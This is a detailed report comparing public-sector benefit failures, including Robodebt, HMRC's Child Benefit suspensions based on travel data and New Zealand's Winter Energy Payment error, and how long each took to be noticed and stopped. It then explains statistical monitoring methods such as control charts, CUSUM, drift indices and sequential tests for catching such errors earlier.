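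The pause did not cover automatic cancellations under a different section of the same Act, and another 45 people lost their benefits that way before DEWR paused those decisions too, on 24 September. The total may be far higher, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) notes concerns about that section and cites a Guardian report of more than 300,000 illegal cancellations. DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman about the original error until late November 2024.

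By 1 December 2025, 604 of the 964 people had received a total of $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. The Ombudsman judged the process unfair because people who wanted to claim further losses had to search for old records to prove how the government's mistake had affected them.

### The delays compared

Some of these dates are matters of judgement, and where the record gives no date for a step, the table combines two delays.

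| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefit | Targeted Compliance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wrong decisions | 2015 | October 2013 | 2014, for the families in the memo | April 2022 |
| Clear warning | Late 2014 | By April 2015 | March 2017 | September 2023 |
| Warning reached someone who could stop the process | February 2015 | No date | By August 2017 | No date |
| Wrong decisions stopped | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 | July 2024 |
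| Time to notice | None | Up to 18 months | 2 to 3 years | 17 months |
| Time to escalate | None | Included below | Up to 5 months | Included below |
| Time to stop | About 4 years | About 4 months, with escalation | 26 months | Almost 10 months, with escalation |

The entries for the time to notice are the least certain. If Services Australia's email of April 2021 counts as a warning, the time to notice in the last column falls from 17 months to zero. The MiDAS date is the month when the backlog of appeals peaked, but the judges and advocates dealing with those appeals probably saw a pattern earlier. The Dutch parents certainly complained before 2017. Better information would therefore tend to shorten the time to notice and lengthen the delays after it.

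### Did the agencies lack a warning?

People in the Australian government knew about Robodebt's legal problem before the first letter went out, because government lawyers had advised on it. In the Dutch case, people knew about the problem for the last two and a half years. Such cases are often described as failures of detection, but that description doesn't fit Robodebt or that period of the Dutch case. An alarm to managers on the first day would have given the Australian departments no new information about the law.

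The description fits the Targeted Compliance Framework better. For 17 of the 27 months, nobody at DEWR seems to have realised that the cancellations were unlawful. Both agencies had quality checks, but DEWR's tests compared the software with the department's own business rules, which contained the same misunderstanding. A chart of weekly cancellations would probably have shown nothing unusual, because the law had changed and the software had not. To find the error, someone needed to read the new section of the Act alongside the code. Even if DEWR had found it on the first day, the unlawful cancellations would have lasted almost 10 months at the pace the department actually responded.

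MiDAS falls somewhere in between. The agency had the evidence in its appeal results, and a manager who tracked the share of fraud findings that judges upheld could have seen that something was badly wrong. Of the four cases, routine monitoring would most plausibly have helped in this one.

### Faulty software and unlawful policy

In each case, the main harm came from software that worked as the agency intended. DHS meant to average people's incomes. In Michigan, a contractor wrote the code, but the agency controlled the rules that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Staff applied the same rules when they handled cases themselves, which helps explain why the state later reversed 44% of the findings that had gone to an investigator.

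The systems also had technical faults. Robodebt sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted one job twice because the employer's name did not match. Government Technology reported signs that MiDAS had taken in bad data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. Officials would neither confirm nor deny this. In April 2020, DEWR's IT staff discovered that an error in the Targeted Compliance Framework was keeping people in the penalty stage too long. DEWR took more than three years to release a fix for this and a similar error, which together affected 1,165 people. The fix then caused another error, which affected 73 people.

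Technical faults and unlawful policies need different people to find and stop them. A tester can find a technical fault by comparing the software with its specification, and an engineer can repair it. Software that correctly carries out an unlawful policy will pass that test, so finding the problem takes someone who knows the law, and ending it often takes a minister or the head of a department. They may have reasons to let the policy continue. The Australian government, for example, had budgeted for $1.7 billion in savings over five years from the package that contained Robodebt, and expected most of that to come from the scheme.

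Fixing technical faults can help an unlawful policy survive. In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman listed many technical problems with Robodebt but accepted its underlying rules. Ministers then cited the report for two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

### What inquiries miss

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so these four cases cannot show how often agencies ignore warnings or whether slow escalation is typical. If an agency's lawyer had raised a similar doubt and the agency had stopped the system within a week, there would have been no royal commission and probably no public record. The British and New Zealand cases in the next section are more recent, but they too became public because something had gone wrong.

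Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. The 2014 legal advice was that averaging "may not be consistent" with the law. Officials receive many cautious legal notes about problems that never arise, and an inquiry picks out the one that proved right. Even investigators who know the outcome can disagree about what people understood at the time. The Royal Commission found that a third official had also knowingly acted in a way that misled the Ombudsman, but the National Anti-Corruption Commission, applying its own legal test, did not find that this official had acted corruptly.

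The objection that inquiries judge with hindsight is weaker where officials hid the warning, because someone who intentionally misleads an ombudsman about legal advice has presumably understood why it matters. The objection is stronger for DEWR, and the Ombudsman allowed for it by criticising the delay after March 2024 more firmly than the months before.

The same investigation also recorded two small errors that DEWR dealt with quickly. DEWR identified one in February 2024 and fixed it in April, then identified the other in May and fixed it in June. Together they affected at most 161 people, and they appear in a public timeline only because the Ombudsman was investigating a more serious failure.

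## Two recent failures recorded in detail: Child Benefit in Britain and benefit reviews in New Zealand

Robodebt and the other long failures lasted from 22 months to more than five years. Two newer ones ended within four months, and officials recorded them in enough detail to date most steps to the week or day. In autumn 2025 Britain's tax authority, HMRC, suspended Child Benefit for thousands of families because airline records suggested they had moved abroad. In 2026 New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development stopped thousands of pensioners' winter payments because of a gap in a new law.

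### Matching families to flights

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim and the child's 16th birthday, so it keeps paying some people who have left. The fullest account of its attempt to find them is *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

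HMRC gave claimants' names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, the interior ministry. The Home Office looked for the claimants in the passenger details that airlines submit before a flight, and told HMRC which of them appeared to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks.

These records had known gaps. A parent who cancels on the morning of a flight may still appear to have left. The UK doesn't collect border control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems don't hold its records of arrivals. The matching at first covered only flights, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned. Someone who flew out of Belfast, came back through Dublin and drove across the land border also seemed to have stayed away. The Home Office advised HMRC that a match was a starting point for enquiries and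 could not settle where anyone lived.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants and found 4,262 matches. Simple checks, such as whether the claimant had died, removed 79. Experienced compliance officers then searched payroll tax records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, and removed another 527. This check could not help the self-employed, who are not in those records. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

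HMRC found 61% of them ineligible, against about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments. It expected the full scheme to save £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the Treasury usually looks for. The 61% may be somewhat too high, because HMRC also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may never have left. Even if the figure is right, 1,411 people who were entitled to their payments lost them for a time. HMRC took the high rate of ineligible claims as confirmation that it should suspend payments before contacting claimants.

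### Three changes before the rollout

Operations staff, analysts and policy staff changed the process at a workshop in May 2025. HMRC had planned to use officers with compliance experience, and the government had announced money for 180 extra counter-fraud staff, according to the Treasury minister Lord Livermore in *Child Benefit* (2025). But experienced officers were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. It thought the payroll check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension.

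In the pilot, the payroll check had removed 13% of the matches that HMRC investigated. The same share of the 23,794 claims in the rollout is about 3,000 families. The pilot had therefore already given a rough indication of the risk, but nobody formally assessed it.

The workshop also replaced the form for trips to the European Economic Area. The pilot form had 14 questions on five pages, and the new one had 73 questions on 14 pages. HMRC wanted more detail because some people who move to Europe keep their right to Child Benefit under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, but it sent the long form to every traveller to those countries, whatever their nationality. It did not test the form or consult its customer service specialists.

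The third change, which nobody decided on, was that the Home Office looked back five years for absences in the rollout, instead of 12 months as in the pilot. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so HMRC did not notice the change until after the rollout had begun. One result was that HMRC suspended benefit for some children who had not been born when the parent was away.

HMRC also needed approval from a cross-government board that oversees data sharing. It presented the pilot results to the board in April 2025, asked in June to make the scheme permanent, and got final approval in July. By then HMRC had dropped the early payroll check at the workshop, but it did not tell the board because it considered the check an internal matter outside the board's remit. The board therefore approved the rollout based on results from a process that HMRC no longer intended to use. Inside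 HMRC, no single senior official was responsible for the scheme.

### What HMRC could see, and when it stopped

HMRC opened about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. It sped up from mid-September and opened 5,240 in the week of 20 October. It counted ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented, but had no direct measure of how eligible families were faring. Complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, perhaps because 24,000 cases are so few among 6.9 million families.

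Phone calls were a better signal. HMRC expected more calls as it opened more enquiries, so the rising total alone was not alarming. But the National Audit Office later divided each week's calls by the number of active enquiries and found that the ratio rose from 4% in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later. The ratio had also reached 10% in August, when there were fewer than 900 active enquiries, so a manager might have taken the September rise for noise. A control chart, which plots a measure against limits based on its usual variation, is one way to tell a real change from noise.

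The Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament in *Child Benefit* that HMRC became aware in mid-October of the effect of dropping the check. HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of that month. In the two weeks from 13 October, while it was working out what had gone wrong, it opened 9,839 enquiries, or 41% of the total. If HMRC had stayed at its August pace until late October, the same delays would have led to about 3,700 suspensions.

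It then trained the temporary staff to do a simplified payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm by phone that they lived in the UK, without sending documents.

### How many of the suspensions were wrong

HMRC's answer to this question changed over several months. Its chief executive first told MPs that about 15% of the suspensions up to 31 October had been wrong, according to the Treasury Committee (2026). Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported that HMRC had resumed payments to 17,048 people, or 71%, by the end of December. In March 2026, HMRC corrected its earlier data after further quality checks and put the share of incorrect claims at 40%, according to the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The first figure was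 probably low because most enquiries were still open.

By April 2026, according to the National Audit Office, HMRC had found 38% of the 23,794 claimants ineligible and 59% eligible, and the rest were still waiting for a final answer. The 59% consists of 8,829 people whose eligibility HMRC confirmed and the 5,327 whom it released after the payroll check. Some of them may have moved abroad, since the simplified check was more lenient than the original and a phone call is weak evidence.

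The missing payroll check explains only part of the damage. If HMRC had done the simplified check first, it would have suspended 18,467 people instead of 23,794, and 8,829 of those 18,467 (48%) would still have been eligible. HMRC's decision to stop the money before asking any questions was more important, and it came before the pilot.

HMRC could not work out how long, on average, eligible families had gone without payments. About 7% of them, roughly 1,000, still had open enquiries at the end of December. By April 2026, HMRC had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

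### Staff made every suspension

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it did not use automated decision-making. A member of staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance, and staff later interpreted the evidence families sent in to decide whether they were eligible.

There is no obvious reason to doubt this, but the officer making the suspension had very little information. HMRC itself described the payroll check as a task that required judgement, and had postponed it. The officer had only to confirm that the claimant was alive, was still receiving the benefit, was not a crown servant posted abroad and was not already under investigation. A program could have done that with much the same result. Like the hypothetical officer with 500 suspension letters to send, the staff could not tell whether a family was living in Spain or had come back on the ferry. A human check catches such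 errors only if the person can look up something that the software did not use.

### Restarting at 50 cases a week

HMRC resumed in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, a separate team to check the handling of every case, and follow-up calls to ask whether people understood the forms. Families now had a month to reply before HMRC suspended payments, and another month before it made a final decision. HMRC again ran the payroll check first. The Home Office added ferry and Channel Tunnel records to its matching, and HMRC excluded Northern Ireland residents who had travelled to Ireland, as well as cases where the child was born after the absence. HMRC increased the number to 100 enquiries a week in the second half of April. This was a staged rollout, in which an agency starts with few cases and adds more only while the results stay acceptable. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026),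 later told MPs that this cautious phase had succeeded and that the scheme was now routine work.

The National Audit Office thought HMRC should continue, and "should not be deterred by this experience". HMRC put the gross savings from the first rollout at £60 million, less than half of the £128 million it had expected in the first year, mainly because it opened fewer enquiries. It still expected to save about £366 million over five years. It had not yet calculated the cost of correcting the mistakes.

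HMRC would lose little of this money by waiting for a reply before suspending anyone's payments. At 2026–27 rates, four more weeks of Child Benefit for all 9,010 ineligible claimants would cost about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two. HMRC could try to recover some of that afterwards.

### A winter payment that the law forgot to protect

New Zealand gave more of the work to software. Since March 2026 the Ministry of Social Development has had to review certain benefits at least once every 52 weeks, which means checking about 330,000 people a year. According to the ministry's statement on the bill, *Social Security (Mandatory Reviews) Amendment Bill* (2025), software asks people to confirm their details and renews the benefit if nothing has changed. If they don't reply in time, it suspends the benefit and in most cases cancels it eight weeks later. Staff deal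 with anyone who reports a change.

The ministry consulted the Privacy Commissioner on the draft bill, but no one outside government. The Commissioner expected it to bring in human oversight wherever there was a risk of inaccurate decisions, to help prevent large-scale errors.

The Winter Energy Payment helps with power bills in the colder months, and pensioners get it without a means test. Those who also receive support such as a Disability Allowance have to complete the new review. Officials assumed that the review would not affect the winter payment, so nobody wrote an exemption into the bill. When a pensioner did not return the form, the software stopped the allowance, as intended, but also stopped the winter payment. Parliament had already amended the law on this payment once, in 2019, because it did not match the policy in two other situations, according to the Ministry of Social Development's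 *Addressing errors with the Winter Energy Payment legislation* (2019).

The season's payments began on 28 April 2026. On 30 April a member of staff asked why some people in the new reviews had lost theirs. Staff, clients and MPs' offices kept asking questions for three months, and each time the ministry answered that the system was working as the law required, according to News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an AI-written article on the ministry's own review of the failure. The review called that answer "technically correct" but found that the questions should have prompted someone to ask whether the law was doing what the policy intended. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* (2026) reports that the ministry handled the queries one at a time and did not look for a wider fault.

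In the Targeted Compliance Framework the business rules had departed from the law, but in New Zealand the law itself was wrong because it had an effect nobody had intended. Someone answering a query could compare the Act with what the software had done and find no discrepancy. Only people who knew what the policy was for could have recognised the mistake.

Senior leaders learned the full extent of the problem on 13 August and told the minister, Louise Upston, the same day. By Saturday 15 August the ministry had resumed and backdated all the payments, according to the Otago Daily Times' *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment*. It did this before Parliament had corrected the law.

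The opposition blamed the government for passing the bill under urgency, a procedure that cuts short parliamentary scrutiny, and a public service union blamed job cuts. The Otago Daily Times' *'I accept responsibility': Minister fronts on MSD failures* reported Upston's reply that officials had left out the exemption much earlier, while developing the policy.

### A backlog that only the files could reveal

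The same reviews caused a separate failure. The Ministry of Social Development's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) reports that the ministry had expected one-third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did. Software could finish only the unchanged cases, so staff had to deal with about 800 of every 1,000 replies instead of 333. Staff also had more work because fewer people than expected used the online form and because a fault in the ministry's email alerts left some people unaware that they had a letter waiting.

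The software's deadlines stayed the same while unprocessed replies piled up. Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner, handed in his documents on 21 July, a week before they were due. On 28 July his Disability Allowance stopped because nobody had processed them, and the gap in the law meant his winter payment stopped as well. His next fortnightly payment was about $200 short, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*. The ministry paid him back the following week.

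The ministry could count the people who had lost the winter payment fairly quickly, since the same rule had affected all of them. It announced 14,862 in August and raised this to 16,270 in September after finding two groups it had missed. The backlog was much harder to measure, because the ministry had suspended benefits both for people who ignored the review and for people whose replies had not been read, and it could not tell them apart in its reports. A searchable record of when each reply arrived might have been enough. In August the ministry said it could not give a number because the information was in individual client files, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Louise Upston refuses to apologise after benefits wrongly suspended*.

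Staff then read about 51,000 files one by one. They found 2,460 people on a main benefit, with average arrears of $390, and 11,990 people on supplementary assistance, with average arrears of $140. In some cases the ministry had lifted the suspension before the next payment was due, so the person lost nothing. The figures for the winter payment and the backlog add up to more than 30,000, but that total counts some people, like Evison, more than once.

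### Where the time went

The table leaves out the New Zealand backlog because the ministry has not published the date of the first wrong suspension. The ministry cleared the backlog in mid-August.

| | Child Benefit | Winter Energy Payment |
|---|---|---|
| First wrong decisions | Early August 2025 | 28–30 April 2026 |
| Someone noticed | Mid-October 2025 | 30 April 2026 |
| Warning reached someone who could stop the process | No separate date | 13 August 2026 |
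| Wrong decisions stopped | End of October 2025 | 15 August 2026 |
| Time to notice | About 10 weeks | Up to 2 days |
| Time to escalate | Included below | 105 days |
| Time to stop | About 2 weeks, with escalation | 2 days |
| People wrongly affected | About 14,000 | 16,270 |

Most of HMRC's delay came before it noticed anything, so a measure that showed the trouble in September would have helped. The New Zealand ministry's delay came almost entirely after the error had been noticed. If the question of 30 April had reached senior leaders within a week, and they had acted as fast as they did in August, the error would have lasted about 11 days instead of 109. In that case, assuming the suspensions came at a steady rate, about 1,600 pensioners would have lost payments.

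Both times to notice are debatable. The New Zealand employee asked a question but may not have suspected a pattern. If that question doesn't count as noticing, the time to notice was more than three months, because nobody recognised a pattern until shortly before 13 August. Even so, the ministry had the evidence in its own queries from the first week. HMRC's time to notice may have been longer than 10 weeks, because the people at the workshop in May could have predicted some of the wrong suspensions from the pilot.

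The two records also differ in quality. The National Audit Office is independent of HMRC, but it relied on HMRC's unaudited data and on its account of when HMRC noticed the problem. One of the New Zealand ministry's own managers wrote its review, and an outside director checked it. The review still describes the ignored questions frankly.

Like the four older failures, these two can't show how long such delays usually last, but they can disprove general claims, such as the claim that an agency is safe from mass error as long as a person makes each decision, or that errors persist because nobody inside the agency has seen them.

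They also suggest why these two agencies stopped so much faster than the Australian government did over Robodebt. Their leaders had not wanted the wrong suspensions and gave up little by ending them. HMRC kept most of its expected savings, and the pensioners' arrears came to at most a few hundred dollars each. Stopping Robodebt meant abandoning a policy and the savings expected from it. Public pressure on both agencies probably helped too, and an agency that discovers a similar fault in private might take longer to act.

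## Monitoring an agency's own data for unusual patterns

HMRC's ratio of phone calls to open enquiries jumped about two weeks before HMRC noticed that it was suspending the wrong families. Most agencies already have several measures like this in data files, work queues and call logs kept for other purposes. The table lists seven, roughly in the order they change after a fault begins.

| Measure | When it moves | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
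|---|---|---|---|
| Input data, such as blank fields or file sizes | The same day | Late, missing or garbled files | A wrong rule applied to good data |
| Share of cases flagged | At each matching or scoring run | A changed setting or score threshold | Changes that leave the total the same |
| Share of adverse decisions | At each decision run | A sudden wave of refusals or suspensions | Steady errors |
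| Calls per open case | Days or weeks after the letters go out | Decisions that surprise people, confusing letters | Harm to people who don't call |
| Staff overrides | Once staff have worked through some cases | Results that look wrong on the file | Faults that the file doesn't show |
| Reversals on review or appeal | Months later | Misread law, weak evidence | Harm to people who never appeal |
| Re-decision of a random sample | Whenever the agency does it | Errors of any age, including from the first day | Rare errors, and errors the reviewers share |

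Input data usually gives the fastest warning. In the earlier example of the garbled payroll files, the number of claims with no reported wages would have jumped on 1 April, 20 days before the team leader noticed the pattern.

HMRC missed that the Home Office was searching a longer period of travel records than in the pilot, because a total can hide a change in the records it counts. Plotting the absences by date would have exposed the change at once, since the pilot's 12-month search could not return an absence from three years earlier.

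Overrides are harder to interpret, because a low override rate may mean that the software is right or that staff have stopped checking it. Tempest-Walters (2025), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes recording every override in a standard form, alongside the software's recommendation and the reason given for it, so that an institution can see where its experts repeatedly disagree with an AI system. This is a concept paper, and later studies would need to test whether such records predict bad outcomes.

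### Rules that are wrong from the first day

Most of these measures detect errors by showing a change. If a rule is already wrong when the service opens, the series includes the wrong decisions from the start, so the chart stays flat. The agency then has to compare the service with something outside the series, such as a pilot or a fresh decision by a person.

A fair comparison between a pilot and a rollout uses cases of the same age, for instance the results eight weeks after each enquiry opened. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC confirmed 54% of the matches it investigated as ineligible in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. That drop looks like a clear warning, but an early tally would have made the rollout look far worse than it was, because HMRC settled the eligible cases much sooner. By the end of December 2025, it had finished 93% of the cases it eventually found eligible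 and only 10% of those it found ineligible.

Random re-decision is quicker. Staff draw a random sample of the software's decisions and decide each case again from the original evidence, ideally without seeing the software's answer. If an error affects a share q of cases, the chance that a sample of m cases contains none of them is:

(1 − q)^m

HMRC was short of experienced staff, but it could surely have spared one experienced officer to run the payroll check on 50 of the claims it suspended in the first fortnight of August. At the pilot's rate of 13%, the officer could have expected to find six or seven people who still had jobs in Britain, and the chance of finding none was about 1 in 1,000. When HMRC finally ran a simpler check on the whole rollout, it removed 22%, which would be 11 of the 50.

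Small samples often miss rare errors. A sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing an error that affects one case in 1,000, and an agency that wants a 95% chance of catching it needs to sample about 3,000 cases. It can reduce that number by sampling separately from the kinds of case where it expects errors. Reviewers also need to check cases against the law itself, because an agency's business rules may contain the same mistake as its software, as they did in the Targeted Compliance Framework.

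### Control charts and CUSUM

When calls rise from 4% of open cases to 8%, a manager has to judge whether something has changed or the figure is just fluctuating. A control chart draws limits around the usual level:

limits = average ± 3σ

Here σ (sigma) is the measure's usual variation. If a process is stable and its data are normally distributed, about one point in 370 falls outside these limits, according to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a page from SigmaXL, which sells charting software. A chart with one point a week would therefore give a false alarm about once every seven years.

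The result depends heavily on how the analyst estimates σ. For a share, such as calls per open case, a binomial chart calculates it from the average share p and the number of cases n:

σ = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

This assumes that cases are independent and all have the same odds. When n is in the thousands, the limits become so narrow that ordinary differences between weeks fall outside them. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* describes this problem in infection data.

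On a moving-range chart, the analyst estimates σ from the series itself by averaging the absolute differences between successive points and dividing by 1.128. This allows for ordinary variation between weeks but assumes that every point is based on a similar number of cases. Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed (2026), in *The I′-chart*, give an example from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes. The patients' average blood sugar measure went above the limit in April 2020, but far fewer children than usual had come in that month because of the first Covid lockdown. The I′-chart ("I prime") has wider limits when there are few cases and narrower ones when there are many, and the April point was unremarkable on it. Anhøj and colleagues warn that the limits on either chart are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points.

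These limits judge each point separately, so a modest but lasting rise can stay inside them for a long time. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess instead:

new total = old total + this week's value − (average + k)

The CUSUM total starts at zero, and the analyst resets it to zero whenever it would turn negative. The allowance k, typically 0.5σ, stops small fluctuations from building up. The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold h, typically 4σ or 5σ according to SigmaXL's *Tabular CUSUM*. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that a stable process gives a false alarm about once every 465 points when k is 0.5σ and h is 5σ.

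CUSUM suits rare events, which are hard to judge one week at a time. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied it to a year of births to track how many babies had low Apgar scores, which are quick ratings of a newborn's condition. There were 27 such babies, compared with about 17 expected at the usual rate, and the chart signalled the rise. The paper recommends checking the data first when investigating a signal, because a change in the recorded rate doesn't necessarily mean worse care.

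### The charts applied to HMRC's weekly figures

The National Audit Office (NAO) published weekly counts of calls and active enquiries for HMRC's rollout, which can be used to calculate when each chart would have raised an alarm. The calculation below is this report's own, and neither the NAO nor HMRC has endorsed it.

The baseline is the six weeks from 11 August 2025, when calls were 9.8%, 9.2%, 6.6%, 4.8%, 8.0% and 4.3% of active enquiries. These average 7.12%. Successive weeks differ by 2.37 percentage points on average, so σ is 2.37 ÷ 1.128, or 2.10 points.

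The moving-range limit is 7.12 + 3 × 2.10, or 13.4%. The ratio reached 13.0% in the week of 29 September, just under the limit, and first exceeded it in the week of 27 October, at 16.0%.

For the CUSUM, the average plus the allowance is 7.12 + 1.05, or 8.17%, and the threshold is 4 × 2.10, or 8.4 points. The week of 22 September adds nothing because its rate, 7.67%, is below 8.17%. The next week adds 13.05 − 8.17, or 4.88 points, and the week of 6 October adds 11.88 − 8.17, or 3.71 points, which brings the total to about 8.6 points, just over the threshold.

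The binomial chart and the I′-chart use a slightly different average, 6.45%, which is all the baseline calls divided by all the baseline enquiries. In the week of 22 September, the binomial limit for 5,252 active enquiries was 7.47%, and the ratio of 7.67% exceeded it. The ratio was below the I′-chart's limit of 10.0% that week but exceeded it the next, when the limit was 9.2% and the ratio was 13.0%.

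| Chart | First signal, week of | Figures complete on | Suspensions after that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binomial | 22 September | 29 September | About 17,800 |
| I′-chart | 29 September | 6 October | About 14,200 |
| CUSUM | 6 October | 13 October | About 10,200 |
| Moving-range | 27 October | 3 November | None |

The last column leaves out about 370 enquiries that HMRC opened at the end of October without suspending payments.

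A CUSUM chart would have raised an alarm on Monday 13 October, before 10,200 of the 23,794 suspensions. HMRC became aware of the trouble around mid-October anyway, at most a few days later, and then took about two weeks to stop the suspensions. If it had taken two weeks from the CUSUM alarm, it would have stopped on 27 October and avoided fewer than 400 of those 10,200 suspensions. With the I′-chart, the same two weeks would have ended on 20 October, sparing about 5,600 people, some of them ineligible.

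The binomial chart gave the earliest signal, but that signal was not very reliable, because three of the six baseline weeks also fell outside the chart's limits, two above and one below. A manager who had used the chart since August would probably have stopped paying attention to it.

Six points are far too few for a reliable baseline, and hindsight influenced the choice of measure, weeks and settings. Raising the CUSUM threshold from 4σ to the equally common 5σ delays the signal to the week of 13 October. The weekly ratios also aren't independent, because the same enquiry stays active for many weeks.

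The baseline weeks were also flawed, because HMRC had dropped the early payroll check before the rollout began. The charts therefore could not have detected its removal. They showed a rise in calls, which may have had a harmless cause. Letters take days to arrive, so when HMRC suddenly opened many more enquiries in mid-September, the ratio would first fall and then recover as people read their letters. That could explain part of the jump from 4.3% to 13.0%, though the ratio then stayed above anything in the baseline. An alarm would have been a good reason to check 50 files.

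### Looking for drift before the outcomes are known

Software that scores claims for fraud poses a similar problem, because the agency may wait months to learn which scores were right. In the meantime it can test for drift by comparing recent cases with older ones. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bands and adds up, over all the bands:

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

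Suppose a model used to rate 50% of claims as low risk, 30% as medium and 20% as high, and now rates 30% as low, 30% as medium and 40% as high. The low band adds 0.10 to the population stability index (PSI), the medium band adds nothing and the high band adds 0.14, for a total of 0.24. Under a common industry rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 counts as drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions, which here is 20 percentage points.

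Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested such measures on 1.37 million loans from the American company Lending Club. He trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and used four drift measures to track its inputs and scores until 2018. The measures changed when he distorted borrowers' incomes and debts, but none changed when he left the applications alone and reversed the recorded outcomes of up to a quarter of the loans, because the measures don't use outcomes. So if parliament changes who is entitled to a benefit and the same kinds of people keep applying, drift measures won't detect that the software is wrongly refusing people.

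Drift tests also react to harmless changes. Even in the undistorted loan data, all four measures exceeded their thresholds every year from 2012, as the economy and the mix of borrowers changed. Comparing each year with 2008 was a deliberately hard test, and an agency could update its reference period. But if it updates too often, a slowly developing fault becomes part of the baseline. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes tracking disagreement between plausible versions of a model, which is meant to flag only shifts that make its predictions worse. The method's mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about how the data change, which an agency would struggle to verify without outcomes.

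### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

An agency that runs an ordinary statistical test every week will almost certainly get a false alarm before long. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Sequential tests solve this problem and are easiest to understand as a bet.

Suppose an agency believes that at most 5% of its decisions are wrong, and staff re-decide random cases one by one. A sceptic starts with £1 and, on each case, bets one nineteenth of the money (about 5.3%) at odds of 19 to 1 that the decision was wrong. The money doubles if the decision was wrong and shrinks by 5.3% if it was right. When exactly 5% of decisions are wrong, the bet is fair, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A result called Ville's inequality limits how lucky the sceptic can get in a fair game:

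chance that the money ever reaches £(1/α) ≤ α

If α is 5%, the alarm goes off when the sceptic's money reaches £20. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5%, however often anyone checks and however long the monitoring lasts. If 22% of decisions were wrong, which is the share that HMRC's late payroll check removed, the sceptic would typically reach £20 after about 30 cases.

The sceptic can make the same bet without any cases being re-decided, by betting on how unusual each new case looks compared with earlier ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software that does this and, in its example, waits until the stake has grown a thousandfold before raising an alarm, which corresponds to an α of 0.1%. But Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Conformal Blindness*, constructed a very large shift in the data that leaves the distribution of these rankings unchanged, so the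 sceptic cannot expect to win. Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm but does not guarantee that a test will detect a real fault.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few checked cases with many unchecked ones. A second model predicts the right answer in every case, and the checked cases show how far off its predictions are. Suppose the model estimates that 3% of 3,000 unchecked decisions and 3% of 200 checked decisions are wrong, but staff find that 8% of the checked ones are wrong. The corrected estimate is 3% + (8% − 3%), or 8%. The correction keeps the estimate right on average even if the second model is inaccurate, and if the model is accurate, the estimate fluctuates less than one based on the 200 checked cases alone. The alarm goes off when even a cautious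 lower estimate of the error rate exceeds the permitted level.

In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small language model using one checked answer and 15 unchecked ones at each step, and began giving it harder questions at step 200. Its average error since the start passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and a method that used only the checked answers did so at about step 530. Adding the unchecked answers therefore cut the delay from about 250 steps to about 220, which is useful, but detection still depended mostly on the checked answers. In a separate test on images, a method that used no checked answers never raised the alarm. An agency that checks none of its cases cannot use the combined method.

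### False alarms when an agency watches many groups

A national total can hide a fault that affects only one group. About 800 of the people in HMRC's rollout lived in Northern Ireland, where the land border made the travel records especially misleading. They were 3% of the total, so even if all their suspensions had been wrong, the overall figures would hardly have changed.

Splitting the data solves that problem but causes more false alarms. If an agency keeps a weekly chart for each of 200 offices, and each chart gives a false alarm once in 370 points, the agency can expect about 28 false alarms a year. Staff who investigate them all may have little time left for real alarms.

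Statisticians often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that this conflicts with ordinary monitoring. Any chart that would eventually give a false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%, because if nothing ever goes wrong and the agency waits for the first alarm, that alarm is false, however long the wait. Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose dividing the error rate by the expected length of monitoring. An agency that would accept a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 50 weeks would set its limit at 0.2% per week.

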